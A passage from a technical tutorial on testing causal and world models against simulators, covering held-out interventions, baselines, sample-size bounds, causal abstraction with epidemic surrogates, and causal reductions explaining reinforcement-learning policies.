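| 120 − 5 × workers | 115 | 125 | −10 |

The last rule gets a perfect score even though it implies that hiring loses money compared with dismissing, which is the opposite of the truth. This happens because d is a distance and has no sign, so Δ_M and Δ_S are both 10. For numerical outcomes, it is better to compare the signed differences.

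A model can also have a large prediction error and still get the difference between actions right. If it omits a fixed fee of 30 per step, its predictions for hiring and dismissing are off by the same amount, so the difference between them is exactly right. That model could support an explanation of why the agent hired instead of dismissing, but not one that includes how much money the agent would have.

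*Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) uses this kind of test on a robot in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The researchers set the forward command to 0.25 or −0.25 and measured how the robot's velocity over the next second differed from its velocity under a command of zero. They compared this response with the responses of two learned models. Both commands were within the range of the training data, so the test did not cover commands outside that range.

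### Four grades of held-out intervention

"Held out" can mean several things, and the weakest meaning supports far less than the strongest. To illustrate them, suppose the mining game also has a tool level, normally 1, that multiplies the workers' output:

money′ = money + 5 × workers × tools

| What is new in the test | Example | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws | Set workers to 6, as in the fitting data, but with fresh randomness | The model has not just memorised particular runs |
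| Values | Fit with 6 and 12 workers, test with 9 or 20 | The equation has the right shape at the tested values |
| Variables | Fit with interventions on workers only, test by setting tools | The model has the right effects for a variable that nobody had set |
| Combinations | Fit with workers and tools set separately, test with both set at once | The model captures how the effects combine |

A random split of the records usually tests a model only on new random draws from interventions it has already seen, because records of the same intervention end up in both the training and test sets. Testing it on new interventions requires holding out every record of a particular intervention value, variable or combination.

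Held-out values may lie between the values used for fitting or beyond them. Suppose the mine has room for only 15 workers to dig. A model fitted with 6 and 12 workers correctly predicts an income of 45 with 9 workers. That success is no evidence that the model is accurate with 20 workers, where it predicts 100 and the simulator gives 75.

*Differentiable Causal Discovery from Interventional Data* (2020) tested models on interventions whose target variables were not intervened on in training. It trained each method on all the data except those from one intervention, then measured how probable the fitted model made the held-out results. In a set of protein measurements, the held-out intervention targeted a protein called Akt. The score ignored the model's equation for Akt, because the intervention replaces that equation. A model can pass such a test only if the target variable varied in the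 training data without being intervened on.

Changing several variables at once shows whether their effects add, multiply or interfere. Suppose income is 60 with 12 workers and a tool level of 1. Raising workers to 20 adds 40, and raising the tool level to 2 adds 60. A model that adds the two effects predicts an income of 160 when both change, but the simulator gives 200. This model would pass both single-variable tests, but if the agent bought tools after hiring, an explanation drawn from the model would underestimate the benefit of the tools.

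These grades are not strictly ordered by difficulty. Setting a new variable is an easy test if that variable affects almost nothing, and setting a familiar variable to an extreme value can be a hard one. Reporting results separately for each grade is more informative than pooling the results.

### States that the simulator could never reach

Some interventions create states that no sequence of actions could produce. A player who starts with 12 workers and hires at most one per step has at most 15 after three steps, so setting workers to 20 at that point creates an unreachable state. The simulator's rule still applies to it, and the income is still 100.

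*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) divides states into three kinds to test agents. On-policy states are those the agent meets when following its own policy. Off-policy states are those it could meet under some other policy but doesn't under its own. Unreachable states are valid inputs to the transition function that no policy has more than a negligible probability of reaching. A configuration outside the function's domain, such as −3 workers in the mining game, doesn't count as a state.

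Testing off-policy states requires no special access to the simulator. The tester can let the agent play, make it take a few random actions, and start the test from there, or start from a state that a person or another agent reached. Unreachable states require editing the simulator's internal state by adding or removing objects or changing their properties. Witty and colleagues built a version of the Atari game Amidar that allows such edits. In Amidar, the player earns points by traversing the line segments of a grid. When the researchers filled in one segment before the start, which brought the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, the agent's reward fell by an order of magnitude.

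That experiment tested an agent, not a causal model, but the same division is useful for both. A claim about the rules of the game, such as "each worker brings in 5 units", should also hold in unreachable states, and testing there can separate the effects of variables that always change together in play. An explanation of one decision usually depends only on states that could follow from the available actions. A model that fails only in unreachable states may still support that explanation, so results from reachable and unreachable states should not be averaged.

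### What to compare a score with

An error of 10 units could be excellent or useless, depending on what it is compared with. The lower standard is a no-effect prediction, which assumes the outcome will be the same as it would have been without the intervention. This prediction can replace the "nothing changes" baseline in the earlier skill score. In the mining game, the rule money + 60 makes a no-effect prediction whenever the comparison starts from 12 workers, so its skill score there is exactly 0, even though it fits the log perfectly.

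When outcomes are random, even a perfect model won't get a measured distance of zero, because both distributions are estimated from a finite number of runs. When Peyrard and West compared random causal models with themselves, the estimated distance started above zero and fell as they drew more samples. In a simulator, one can estimate how much distance comes from sampling alone by running two separate batches under the same intervention and measuring the distance between them.

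In the mine with random seams and ten workers, the share of rich seams differs between two batches of 100 simulator runs by about 5.6 percentage points on average, which gives a Wasserstein distance of about 3.4. A model that scores 3.4 against 100 simulator runs is therefore indistinguishable from a perfect one. With 10,000 runs in each batch, the average distance due to chance drops to about 0.34, so a score of 3.4 shows a real error.

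*Diversity by Design* (2025) introduced similar baselines for models of gene activity. One uses half the cells that received an intervention to predict the other half. The other two, the average of the untreated cells and the average of all treated cells, are deliberately poor predictions. Common scores often failed to detect models that predicted the same average response to every intervention. When the researchers gave more weight to the genes that each intervention changed, the half-sample prediction scored best, as it should.

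A model can also have a low average error and still fail badly on one intervention. If it is exact in 49 tests and wrong by 40 in one, its average error is 0.8. *Prediction transfer does not imply reliability transfer in single-cell foundation models* examined 116 held-out genetic interventions and found that the same model predicted some responses closely and made large errors on others. The report should therefore give the worst error, and the intervention that produced it, alongside the average. A search for bad cases may still find a larger error, because this one is only the worst among the interventions tested.

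### How many tests are enough

Suppose each test either passes or fails by the chosen threshold, and the true failure rate is p. By the formula used earlier for missing a rare rule, n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3/n. With no failures in 300 tests, the failure rate is below about 1%. With one failure in 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

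The limit applies only to the distribution the tests came from. If all 300 tests set the number of workers between 10 and 14, the result gives no assurance about 20 workers. Even within that distribution, if the failure rate is just under 1%, all the failures could occur in the one situation that an explanation is about. When an explanation relies on a particular intervention, it is better to test that intervention directly than to infer from a low overall failure rate that the model predicts it accurately.

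The tests must also be independent. If 300 tests start from only three saved games, a quirk of one game can affect a third of them. The effective number of tests may then be much closer to 3 than to 300.

### Vakalis's audit of world models

Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, applied matched interventions to neural networks that predict how simulated robots will move. These world models have no causal graph, and their internal states are long lists of unlabelled numbers, so Vakalis trained simple decoders, called probes, to read quantities such as speed from those states. As with a causal model, the test is whether the model's predictions change as the simulator does when an action changes.

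Vakalis used two measures. To compute the coarser one, operator error, Vakalis had the model predict several steps ahead, decoded a set of task variables from its final state, and compared them with the simulator's values after the same actions. Vakalis applied this measure to five published sizes of TD-MPC2, the planning agent, on a task where a simulated cheetah has to run.

As operator error grew, the agent's return fell, with a rank correlation of −0.90. Reward-prediction error stayed between 0.03 and 0.09. The largest model, with 317 million parameters, had nearly the lowest reward error but the highest operator error, and its return collapsed. Checking only the predicted rewards would not have revealed this problem in advance.

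However, the evidence for a general relationship is thin. With five models, a rank correlation of −0.90 means the order is one swap away from a perfect reversal. A random ordering of five models would come at least this close about 4% of the time. The models are also not independent, because they share one training recipe. Vakalis presents the result as a warning sign, not a rule for choosing models.

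Operator error can't show why a prediction is wrong. The model's state may lack the relevant information, or may contain it but change it incorrectly. Vakalis's finer instrument separates these cases with three gates:

- **Capture.** Can the probe read the variable from the model's encoding of a real starting state?
- **Real-effect resolvability.** After an action in the simulator, can the probe detect the action's effect from the encoding of the real final state?
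- **Propagation.** When the model predicts the final state itself, does the decoded effect match the real one?

Vakalis interprets the propagation result only if the other two gates pass. Otherwise the model is "uncertified", which means the audit could not test it, not that it did well. The propagation gate compares the model with a prediction of no effect and with an "oracle", which is the same probe applied to the real final state. The oracle includes the probe's own errors, so those errors don't count against the model.

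The main test used three versions of LeWorldModel, a network that learns to predict video without any information about the task. From each starting state, Vakalis compared different pulses to the cheetah's motors and measured the effect on its speed five steps later. The test had 96 groups of three starting states, with six comparisons per state, for a total of 1,728 comparisons per version. Because comparisons within a group are related, Vakalis calculated the margins of error from the 96 groups rather than from the individual comparisons. Vakalis used 48 other groups to fix the probes and thresholds before the evaluation began.

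| Task and model | Capture R² | Real-effect R² | Predicted-effect R² | Clearly below zero | Worse than oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, LeWorldModel | 0.579 to 0.609 | 0.127 to 0.198 | −6.33 to −3.36 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Cheetah, PreJEPA | Passed | About 0.390 | −0.005 to 0.064 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Finger Spin, LeWorldModel | 0.539 to 0.555 | 0.733 to 0.789 | −0.869, 0.287 and 0.367 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

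All three cheetah models passed the capture and real-effect gates but failed badly at propagation. Vakalis reports that all three did worse than predicting no effect at all, and an R² of −6.33 means that the squared error was more than seven times the baseline's. The real-effect scores are also low, so the probe was weak even when applied to real outcomes. That makes the exact size of the failure less certain, but a weak probe alone doesn't explain why the models' predictions were so much worse than the oracle's.

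The actions changed the models' internal state in nearly the right direction overall, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect alignment. But the part of that change that encoded speed was almost unrelated to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. A general measure of similarity between predicted and real states would not have revealed this error.

By contrast, the five versions of PreJEPA, another video-based model, predicted effects close to zero, so they were about as accurate as a no-effect prediction. In Finger Spin, where a robot finger spins an object, three LeWorldModel runs differed only in their random starting point for training. One was clearly worse than the no-effect prediction, while the other two captured part of the effect. A good result for one trained model therefore doesn't show that another with the same design will do well.

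The two instruments also gave conflicting results for LeWorldModel. Its operator error was much lower than TD-MPC2's (0.38 against 0.84), yet it had the most severe failures in the finer audit. Vakalis concludes that the instruments measure different properties and that their scores are not comparable. The mining game suggests how such a conflict can arise. Over two steps from 12 workers, the model money + 60 predicts a gain of 120 after hiring, when the true gain is 125. The error is only 4%, even though the model omits the effect of hiring entirely.

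Other results limit what the audit can establish. When Vakalis tested the models on a shared set of starting states and actions, LeWorldModel failed the real-effect gate for states from the task policy, so its propagation there remained uncertified. A separate audit of three TD-MPC2 runs did not get past the first two gates in any main test. The complete results cover two tasks, one outcome variable in each, and a horizon of five steps. They are good evidence that this kind of failure occurs, but they don't show how common it is.

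Vakalis also examined the popular shortcut of training several models and treating disagreement between them as a sign of error. Among the PreJEPA models, disagreement ranked the errors fairly well for actions like those of the task policy (correlation 0.68), but not for random actions (0.03). Disagreement is therefore a poor substitute for testing when interventions lead to situations unlike those in the training data.

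A causal model with named variables needs no probe, so it passes the capture gate automatically. An equivalent of the real-effect gate still applies. Before judging the model, one should check that the intervention changes the simulator's outcome by more than the difference between two batches of runs.

### Held-out interventions in genetics

Geneticists rely heavily on held-out interventions because nobody knows the complete causal graph of a cell. They use CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, to suppress or activate chosen genes, then measure the activity of thousands of others. *Large-Scale Differentiable Causal Discovery of Factor Graphs* (2022) used data from 218,331 melanoma cells, with interventions on 249 genes, and scored each learned graph on interventions held out from training. Variants of one method, NOTEARS, produced extremely sparse graphs and could not predict the held-out effects,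 perhaps because the graphs omitted too many arrows. *PACER* (2026) still evaluates causal models on these data in the same way.

Differences between methods can be too small to rank them. In *Differentiable Cyclic Causal Discovery Under Unmeasured Confounders* (2025), the two best methods in one set of cells had average negative log-likelihoods of 1.375 and 1.385. The standard deviations over repeated trials were 0.103 and 0.039, both well above the 0.010 gap.

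*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven deep learning models, five of them large models pretrained on data from many cells. The data covered interventions on 100 single genes and 124 pairs. Each model was trained on all the single interventions and half the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other half. Every model had a substantially higher error than a baseline that adds the two single-gene effects.

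The models also failed to predict which pairs would have a combined effect different from the sum of their separate effects, doing no better than a baseline that predicts no change from the untreated cells. In a separate test on genes that were not altered in the training data, no model consistently beat a baseline that predicts the average response to the training interventions. For most genes, three of the models made the same prediction whatever the intervention. *Systema* likewise found that simple averages performed about as well as established methods on ten datasets.

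*Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells* points out that predicting no change is a strong baseline because many genetic interventions have small effects. In *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*, Li, You and colleagues (2026) show how misleading raw scores can be as a result. They tested 13 methods on 25 datasets. For unseen single-gene interventions, the correlation between predicted and actual gene activity was above 0.95 on most datasets. But the best method identified an average of 56% of the genes that had changed most, and most of the other methods did not identify these genes reliably.

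Li and colleagues also grouped pairs of genes by whether each gene had appeared separately in the training data. Most models predicted gene activity better when both genes had appeared than when neither had. Pairs of familiar genes mainly test whether a model predicts how the effects combine. If neither gene is familiar, the test also covers the effect of each gene, so pooling the results would hide which kind of error a model had made.

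The choice of score can change which method wins. In *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*, Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods on six datasets. When they scored precision and varied how many of the most affected genes counted, the winning method changed 86.7% of the time. They traced this to the common practice of copying one predicted profile many times and treating each copy as a separate cell, which made tiny effects look statistically significant. Treating repeated tests from one saved game as separate evidence about a simulator would exaggerate the evidence in the same way. Rankings by the other scores were fairly stable, and a random forest, a much older and simpler method, did best overall.

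The larger models may still be useful despite these results. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, notes that they do better on some scores in newer benchmarks, and describes the question as open. In Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' tests of unseen genes, the best approach was a linear model first trained on data from real interventions in another type of cell. Training on this data helped more than training on large amounts of data from undisturbed cells.

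Geneticists also can't observe the same cell with and without an intervention, a limit that simulations don't have. Li and colleagues note that measuring a cell destroys it, so geneticists can only compare groups of cells.

Better tests could also settle whether a causal graph improves predictions under new interventions. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) proposes comparing models that have explicit causal or object structure with ordinary networks given the same computing budget. It predicts that the ordinary networks will cope with changes of action seen in training but do much worse with new objects and delayed effects. If they matched the structured models on new objects and delayed effects too, the case for using explicit structure to improve prediction would be weaker. Ghosh and colleagues found that a model without a graph predicted as well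 as one with a learned graph, which is a reason not to assume that the structured models will do better.

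## Checking a causal model that is coarser than the simulator

An intervention test is simple when the model and the simulator share a variable, because the tester can set that variable to the same value in both. But explanations often use summary variables that the simulator doesn't contain. A simulated epidemic may track 10,000 people one by one, while the explanation uses only the number infected. To test that explanation, the tester first has to decide which changes to individual people count as setting the number of infections to 100.

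### Translating states and interventions

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) uses two maps to define when a coarse causal model agrees with a detailed one. The map τ takes a full simulator state and returns the values of the coarse variables, for example by counting the infected people. The map ω takes an intervention on the simulator and returns the matching intervention on the coarse model.

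With S for the simulator and M for the coarse model, M is an exact transformation of S if, for every intervention ι in a chosen set,

τ(P_S under ι) = P_M under ω(ι)

On the left, we intervene in the simulator, run it, and summarise the outcomes with τ. On the right, we translate the intervention with ω and run the coarse model. Both routes must give the same distribution of outcomes.

Suppose the mining game tracks 20 workers individually, and each worker who is present adds 5 units of income. Let τ count the workers present and leave the income unchanged. If we make workers 1 to 6 present and the rest absent, the simulator gives an income of 30. The translated intervention is do(workers = 6), and the coarse rule 5 × workers also gives 30. The two agree for all of the roughly one million ways to choose who is present, so the coarse model is exact.

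Now suppose that ten of the workers are skilled and bring in 8 units each, while the other ten bring in 2 each. Six skilled workers bring in 48 units and six unskilled ones bring in 12. Both interventions translate to do(workers = 6), so no coarse model can predict both totals.

Whether the coarse model is exact depends as much on the chosen set of interventions as on the maps. If the tester always brings in equal numbers of skilled and unskilled workers, income is again 5 × workers, and the coarse model is exact for that smaller set.

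Rubenstein and colleagues also require every intervention on the coarse model to be the translation, under ω, of at least one intervention in the simulator, so that each coarse prediction is about a change someone could make in the simulator. And if one simulator intervention extends another, its translation must extend the other's translation. In their example, removing two light bulbs from a room extends removing just one of them, and the coarse model has to keep that relation.

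### Why "set infections to 100" is ambiguous

Medical researchers ran into this problem with total cholesterol, which Rubenstein and colleagues use as an example. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which is bad for the heart, and HDL, which is good for it. One diet can raise LDL and another can raise HDL by the same amount. Both have the same effect on total cholesterol but opposite effects on heart disease, so trials that changed the total through diet reached contradictory conclusions.

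Epidemics have the same problem because the position of the cases matters. Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-Based Simulators*, study a simulator with one person in each cell of a square grid. Each person is susceptible, infected or recovered. At every time step:

- A susceptible person with k infected people among the four nearest neighbours becomes infected with probability 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ.
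- An infected person recovers with probability β.
- A recovered person becomes susceptible again with probability γ.

Take a grid of 100 by 100 people with α = 0.1, and infect 100 of them while everyone else is susceptible.

| Position of the 100 cases | Susceptible people next to a case | Expected new infections in one step |
|---|---|---|
| One 10 × 10 block | 40 | 4 |
| Scattered, with no shared neighbours | 400 | 40 |

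A map τ that counts infections returns 100 for both rows, so do(infections = 100) has no single effect.

One remedy is to specify how to choose the cases. If each person starts infected with probability 0.01, independently of the others, the expected number of new infections is about 40. This figure is only right for random placement. An epidemic that has grown to 100 cases on its own will be clustered, because every new case appears next to an old one, so it will spread more slowly. A coarse model fitted to random placements would therefore overestimate how many new infections 100 cases cause in the middle of an ordinary run.

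Another remedy is to add a coarse variable, such as the number of neighbouring pairs in which one person is infected and the other susceptible. When α is small, the expected number of new infections is roughly α times this number. The coarse model must then also predict how this number changes, which again depends on the shape of the clusters.

The same ambiguity can affect the game explanations discussed earlier. The claim "More army units destroy more buildings" has no definite meaning under intervention if the effect of adding units depends on where they are placed.

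In 2019 Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern proposed a stricter definition of abstraction. As Dyer, Bishop and colleagues describe it in the published version of their study, *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Complex Simulation Models* (2024), τ determines ω. This makes it harder to pass off a poor coarse model as faithful by pairing its interventions with convenient but unrelated ones in the simulator.

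### Average and worst-case abstraction error

Coarse models of complex simulators are rarely exact. Dyer and colleagues therefore measure how far a model is from being exact by its abstraction error:

error = E_{ι∼η} [ d( τ(P_S under ι), P_M under ω(ι) ) ]

Here d measures the difference between two distributions, and η gives the weight of each intervention. This is the interventional distance from the previous section with a translation step added. An earlier definition, by Beckers, Frederick Eberhardt and Halpern (2020), takes the largest difference over the set of interventions instead of the average.

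Suppose a coarse model's forecast of peak infections is off by 20 people without a lockdown and by 600 with one.

| Interventions considered | Average error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| No lockdowns | 20 | 20 |
| 10% lockdowns | 78 | 600 |
| 50% lockdowns | 310 | 600 |

The average error depends on how the interventions are weighted, while the worst-case error depends only on which interventions are in the set. Dyer and colleagues prefer the average because policymakers care about some interventions more than others, and because it is practical to minimise in training. They acknowledge that a model with a low average error may still predict some interventions badly.

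The worst-case error protects against that, but it is harder to measure because untested interventions may have larger errors. A single intervention that nobody would ever make can also determine the result.

Neither version shows whether the coarse variables are useful. A model whose only variable is the total population of the grid has zero abstraction error, because nobody in this simulator is born or dies, but it explains nothing about the epidemic.

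### Dyer and colleagues' test with lockdowns

Dyer and colleagues used abstraction error to train surrogates, which are models that stand in for a simulator and need less computation. Their τ counts the susceptible, infected and recovered people at each time step. A lockdown sets α to zero for five steps, starting between steps 5 and 10.

No simple formula converts the simulator's α, the probability of infection per infected neighbour, into the overall infection rate that a surrogate without a grid needs. So instead of fixing ω by hand, they trained a small neural network to translate the simulator's α, β and γ into the surrogate's own values. The initial share of infected people and the timing of the lockdown carried over unchanged.

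They compared three families of surrogate. The simplest, called LODE, uses the standard equations for such an epidemic:

dS/dt = γR − αIS

dI/dt = αIS − βI

dR/dt = βI − γR

S, I and R are the shares of the population in each state, and the surrogate draws its counts at random from these shares. The product IS implies that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, so the equations cannot represent clusters. The LODE-RNN passes the equations' output through a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step and can correct the equations' errors. The LRNN uses a recurrent network without the equations.

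The researchers trained each family separately on two sets of 1,000 simulator runs. The first set had no lockdowns and used randomly chosen initial infections and values of α, β and γ. The second set included lockdowns. The researchers split each set into training and validation runs in five different ways and trained a new surrogate each time. They then tested the surrogates on 1,000 new runs from the mixture with lockdowns, and on a separate set without them. The table gives the median squared errors.

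| Surrogate | Training runs | Error on tests without lockdowns | Error on tests including lockdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| LODE | No lockdowns | 4.36 | 22.39 |
| LODE | Lockdowns included | 18.42 | 8.15 |
| LODE-RNN | No lockdowns | 2.52 | 18.47 |
| LODE-RNN | Lockdowns included | 3.59 | 3.35 |
| LRNN | No lockdowns | 2.95 | 49.44 |
| LRNN | Lockdowns included | 4.13 | 3.48 |

Only the ratios between these errors are safe to interpret. The errors are given in tenths, so the largest is about 4.9, but the preprint's formula cannot give a value above 2.

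The LODE-RNN trained without lockdowns was the best of the six on ordinary runs, so someone who tested only on those runs would have chosen it. On tests that included lockdowns, its error was 5.5 times that of the LODE-RNN trained with lockdowns.

The LODE-RNN trained without lockdowns could also get the direction of an effect wrong. In one example, a lockdown began at step 7 and infections fell in the simulator. The LODE-RNN trained with lockdowns predicted the fall. The one trained without them predicted that the lockdown would temporarily raise infections and that the epidemic would then continue roughly as if there had been no lockdown. Its training runs had included values of α close to zero, but α never changed during a run.

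The plain LODE equations cannot make this mistake, because they produce no new infections when α is zero. Yet their error was also high after training without lockdowns. One possible reason is that ordinary runs reveal too little about the speed of the epidemic. In the equations, a persistent epidemic settles at an infected share of

I = (1 − β/α) / (1 + β/γ)

The level at which infections settle depends only on the ratios between the three rates. Doubling all three leaves that level unchanged but makes infections fall twice as fast during a lockdown. In an ordinary run, the two versions differ only before the epidemic settles, so a surrogate with the wrong rates could still fit most of the run.

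Including lockdowns in training made the surrogates less accurate on ordinary runs. Dyer and colleagues call the drop minor, which is fair for the surrogates with recurrent networks, but the error of the plain equations more than quadrupled, from 4.36 to 18.42. The equations were apparently too rigid to fit runs with and without lockdowns using one translation of the parameters.

The published version also checks how the surrogates rank policies. In the simulator, any lockdown leads to fewer infections than no lockdown. The LRNN trained without lockdowns ranked no lockdown best in one of five repeats and never ranked it worst. No surrogate trained with lockdowns ranked it best, though the plain equations failed to rank it worst in two of five repeats. For an explanation that compares two policies, ranking them correctly may matter more than the squared error.

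A second study in the published version found much the same pattern in a simulated ecosystem of grass, sheep and wolves, where the intervention introduced bears. Training with the intervention again reduced squared error on tests that included it, though by less than in the first study. For the surrogate that combines equations with a network, the error was 1.79 with this training and 2.23 without it. Here the network alone did slightly better, at 1.65, so the evidence that combined surrogates are best is mixed.

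### How far the result extends

The lockdown tests favoured the surrogates trained with lockdowns, because the test interventions came from the same distribution as their training data. The tests covered only two grades of held-out intervention, new random draws and new values within a familiar range. They did not include a second lockdown, a partial one that halves α, or one that starts at step 30. The surrogate that did best might fail on any of these, just as the one trained without lockdowns failed on lockdowns.

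Dyer and colleagues call the surrogates trained on runs without lockdowns "observationally" trained, but say in a footnote that this is a misnomer. Both training sets come from interventions, since the researchers set the initial infections and the parameters in every run. The experiment therefore shows that a surrogate should be trained on the kinds of intervention that people will use it to predict. It doesn't compare passive observation with intervention.

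Such training needs simulator runs, and some researchers have tried to learn an abstraction without any interventions. D'Acunto, Zennaro and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle*, do so using partial knowledge of which detailed variables belong to which coarse ones, such as which brain regions lie in which lobe. They note that the best-fitting map is not unique, and that only the true abstraction is guaranteed to predict interventions correctly. In their main case, reversing the sign of every coarse variable fits the data equally well. An explanation based on the reversed map would present an increase as a decrease. Someone who can intervene in a simulator has little reason to accept this risk. Dyer and colleagues' surrogates ran only about three times as fast as the simulator, so it may be easiest to run the simulator itself for a few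 important interventions.

### What the probability bound gives

Dyer and colleagues prove a bound on how often a surrogate predicts an intervention badly. If d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the simulator has finitely many states, then for any threshold ε,

P(d ≥ ε) ≤ E[CE] / ε

CE is the cross-entropy, the negative of the log-likelihood from earlier. The paper reports an estimate of it from the test runs for every surrogate.

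For the best surrogate, the LODE-RNN trained with lockdowns, it is about 1,990 nats (units of the natural logarithm), so the bound is 1,990/ε. For any threshold ε up to 1,990 nats, the bound is at least 1 and so places no limit on the probability. The threshold would have to be about 39,800 nats for the bound to show that no more than 5% of interventions exceed it.

These thresholds are far too large for the bound to give any assurance that the surrogate is accurate, even though its measured errors are low. Over 50 time steps, the length of the run that Dyer and colleagues plot, 1,990 nats is about 40 per step. A divergence of that size would mean that a typical step was around 10¹⁷ times as probable in the simulator as in the surrogate.

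The weakness comes from replacing the divergence with the cross-entropy, which satisfies

cross-entropy = entropy of the simulator's outcomes + divergence

Entropy measures the simulator's own randomness. In the mine with random seams, it adds 0.69 nats per step to the cross-entropy, even for a perfect model. After about 2,900 steps the total reaches 2,000, and the bound is as weak as the one for the epidemic, although the divergence is zero. Dyer and colleagues use the cross-entropy because the probabilities of the simulator's outcomes are usually too hard to compute.

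The log-likelihoods are much more informative for comparing surrogates. Two surrogates tested on the same interventions have the same entropy term, which cancels when we subtract one cross-entropy from the other. The LODE-RNN trained without lockdowns has a cross-entropy of about 8,400 nats, so its abstraction error is about 6,400 nats higher than that of the LODE-RNN trained with them. Its abstraction error must therefore be at least about 6,400 nats, since the other model's error is a divergence and cannot be negative.

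Counting failures directly, as in the previous section, would be a better way to find out how often a surrogate fails. No failures in 1,000 independent tests would put the failure rate below about 0.3% for interventions drawn from the same distribution.

### Learning one cause of a policy's return

In the epidemic study, people chose the summary variables. Targeted causal reduction instead learns a summary variable that explains changes in one chosen outcome. Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve (2024) introduced it in *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models*. Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, extended it to ask why a trained agent succeeds or fails. The method works as follows:

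1. Run the trained policy in the simulator, but add a small random shift to each action before carrying it out. Repeat many episodes with the same shifts.
2. Add up the rewards to get the return, Y.
3. Learn a function τ₁ that condenses all the states and actions in an episode into one number, Z. Learn another function, ω₁, that condenses all the shifts into a single shift of Z.
4. Fit a coarse model in which Y = αZ + noise, where α is now the strength of the effect of Z on the return. Adjust all the parts together until the coarse model and the simulator respond to the shifts in nearly the same way.

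In the last step, training reduces an approximate abstraction error, which compares means and variances. A separate penalty keeps the distribution of Z close to a bell curve. The coarse model doesn't allow shifts to act on the return directly, so it has to explain every change in return through Z.

A shift adds to the policy's choice, whereas the intervention do(A = a) replaces it. The agent still reacts to what happens, so small shifts keep its behaviour close to normal. Kekić and colleagues made the shifts about as large as they could without seriously reducing the return. For each policy, they collected 100 episodes for each of 100,000 sets of shifts.

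τ₁ is a sum of separate contributions, one for each variable at each time step, so that Z stays readable. Each contribution is a smooth curve, so a heat map can show which values of a variable, at which times, raise or lower Z. The earlier linear method could only show whether higher values of a variable were better or worse on average.

Using a sum also means that the contribution of one variable cannot depend on the value of another, so τ₁ cannot exactly represent a rule such as "swing forward if the ball is close". It can approximate such a rule only when the ball tends to arrive at the same time in every episode.

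### When the learned cause is unique

If many different summaries fitted the simulator equally well, the one that training happened to find would be a poor explanation. Kekić and colleagues prove that an exact summary is unique, apart from its scale and starting point, under these assumptions:

- Each state and action variable is a function of other state and action variables, plus noise, plus any shift. The rewards don't affect the states or actions, and their noise is independent of the noise in those variables.
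- The noise in the states and actions has a probability density whose Fourier transform is never zero. Gaussian noise satisfies this.
- Z has some effect on the return, so α is not zero.
- The coarse model matches the simulator exactly for every possible combination of shifts, of any size, to all the state and action variables.

The proof starts with two summaries that both match exactly. Under every shift, each summary's average must match the average return, so the average difference between them is zero. Shifting the variables recentres the noise distribution, so the difference must average to zero wherever the noise is centred. In Fourier form, the product of the noise's transform and the difference's transform is zero everywhere. The noise's transform is never zero, so the difference must be zero.

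The theorem does not show that an exact summary exists. Kekić and colleagues construct a class of models that have one, and their method recovered the known answer in ten artificial examples. Recovery was harder when the shifts were small compared with the noise.

The theorem also doesn't cover Kekić and colleagues' experiments with trained agents, in which they shifted only the actions, not the states, and the match was approximate. A simulator with deterministic transitions also breaks the assumption about noise, because its state variables have none. The researchers conjecture that if the shifts miss part of the possible range, infinitely many summaries can reduce their main training error to zero. A learned Z is therefore best treated as a hypothesis about the policy, to be tested in the simulator.

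### What the method found in two tasks

In the pendulum task, a motor has to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. The motor is too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so the agent has to build up momentum. Kekić and colleagues shifted the torque during the first 75 of 200 steps and measured the return over the rest.

For one policy, the learned map linked high returns to swinging clockwise from the lower right, and low returns to swinging counterclockwise from the lower left. The researchers then compared episodes by starting side and found an average return of −28.01 ± 0.04 from the right and −30.38 ± 0.04 from the left, according to their conference slides, *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain RL Policies* (2026).

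This is good evidence of a bias in the policy, which the linear method missed. The pendulum's physics are the same in both directions, and the simulator draws the starting angle at random, so the comparison is almost as good as setting the starting side by hand.

For a second policy, ω₁ indicated that more negative torque would raise the return, especially late in the episode. This is likely because, in recorded episodes, the policy often let the pendulum tip over in the positive direction, then swung it through a full turn to bring it back up. A direct test would add a fixed negative torque near the top and compare the returns from the same starting positions.

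The table-tennis task uses a simulated robot arm driven by artificial muscles. The learned map linked high returns to swinging the arm back before the ball arrives and forward as it arrives, and low returns to swinging forward too early. It also linked low returns to balls that travelled towards the outer edge of the table or bounced close to the net. Kekić and colleagues looked at 400 missed balls and found that more passed above the racket than below it, and more on the outer side than the inner.

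The findings about the arm and the ball rest on different kinds of evidence. Shifting the robot's actions changes how the arm moves, so the data include interventions on the swing. But the robot cannot affect the ball before hitting it, so incoming balls differ only because of how the ball gun launched them. The claim that some balls are harder to return therefore needs its own test, in which the simulator launches balls along chosen paths while the arm starts from the same position each time.

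## Testing counterfactual claims by replaying the simulator

"Had the agent built barracks, it would have lost" is a claim about one episode. Running the game 1,000 times with barracks and 1,000 times without would show how often the agent wins in each case. Those win rates measure the average effect of the intervention, which may not determine whether the agent would have lost in that particular episode.

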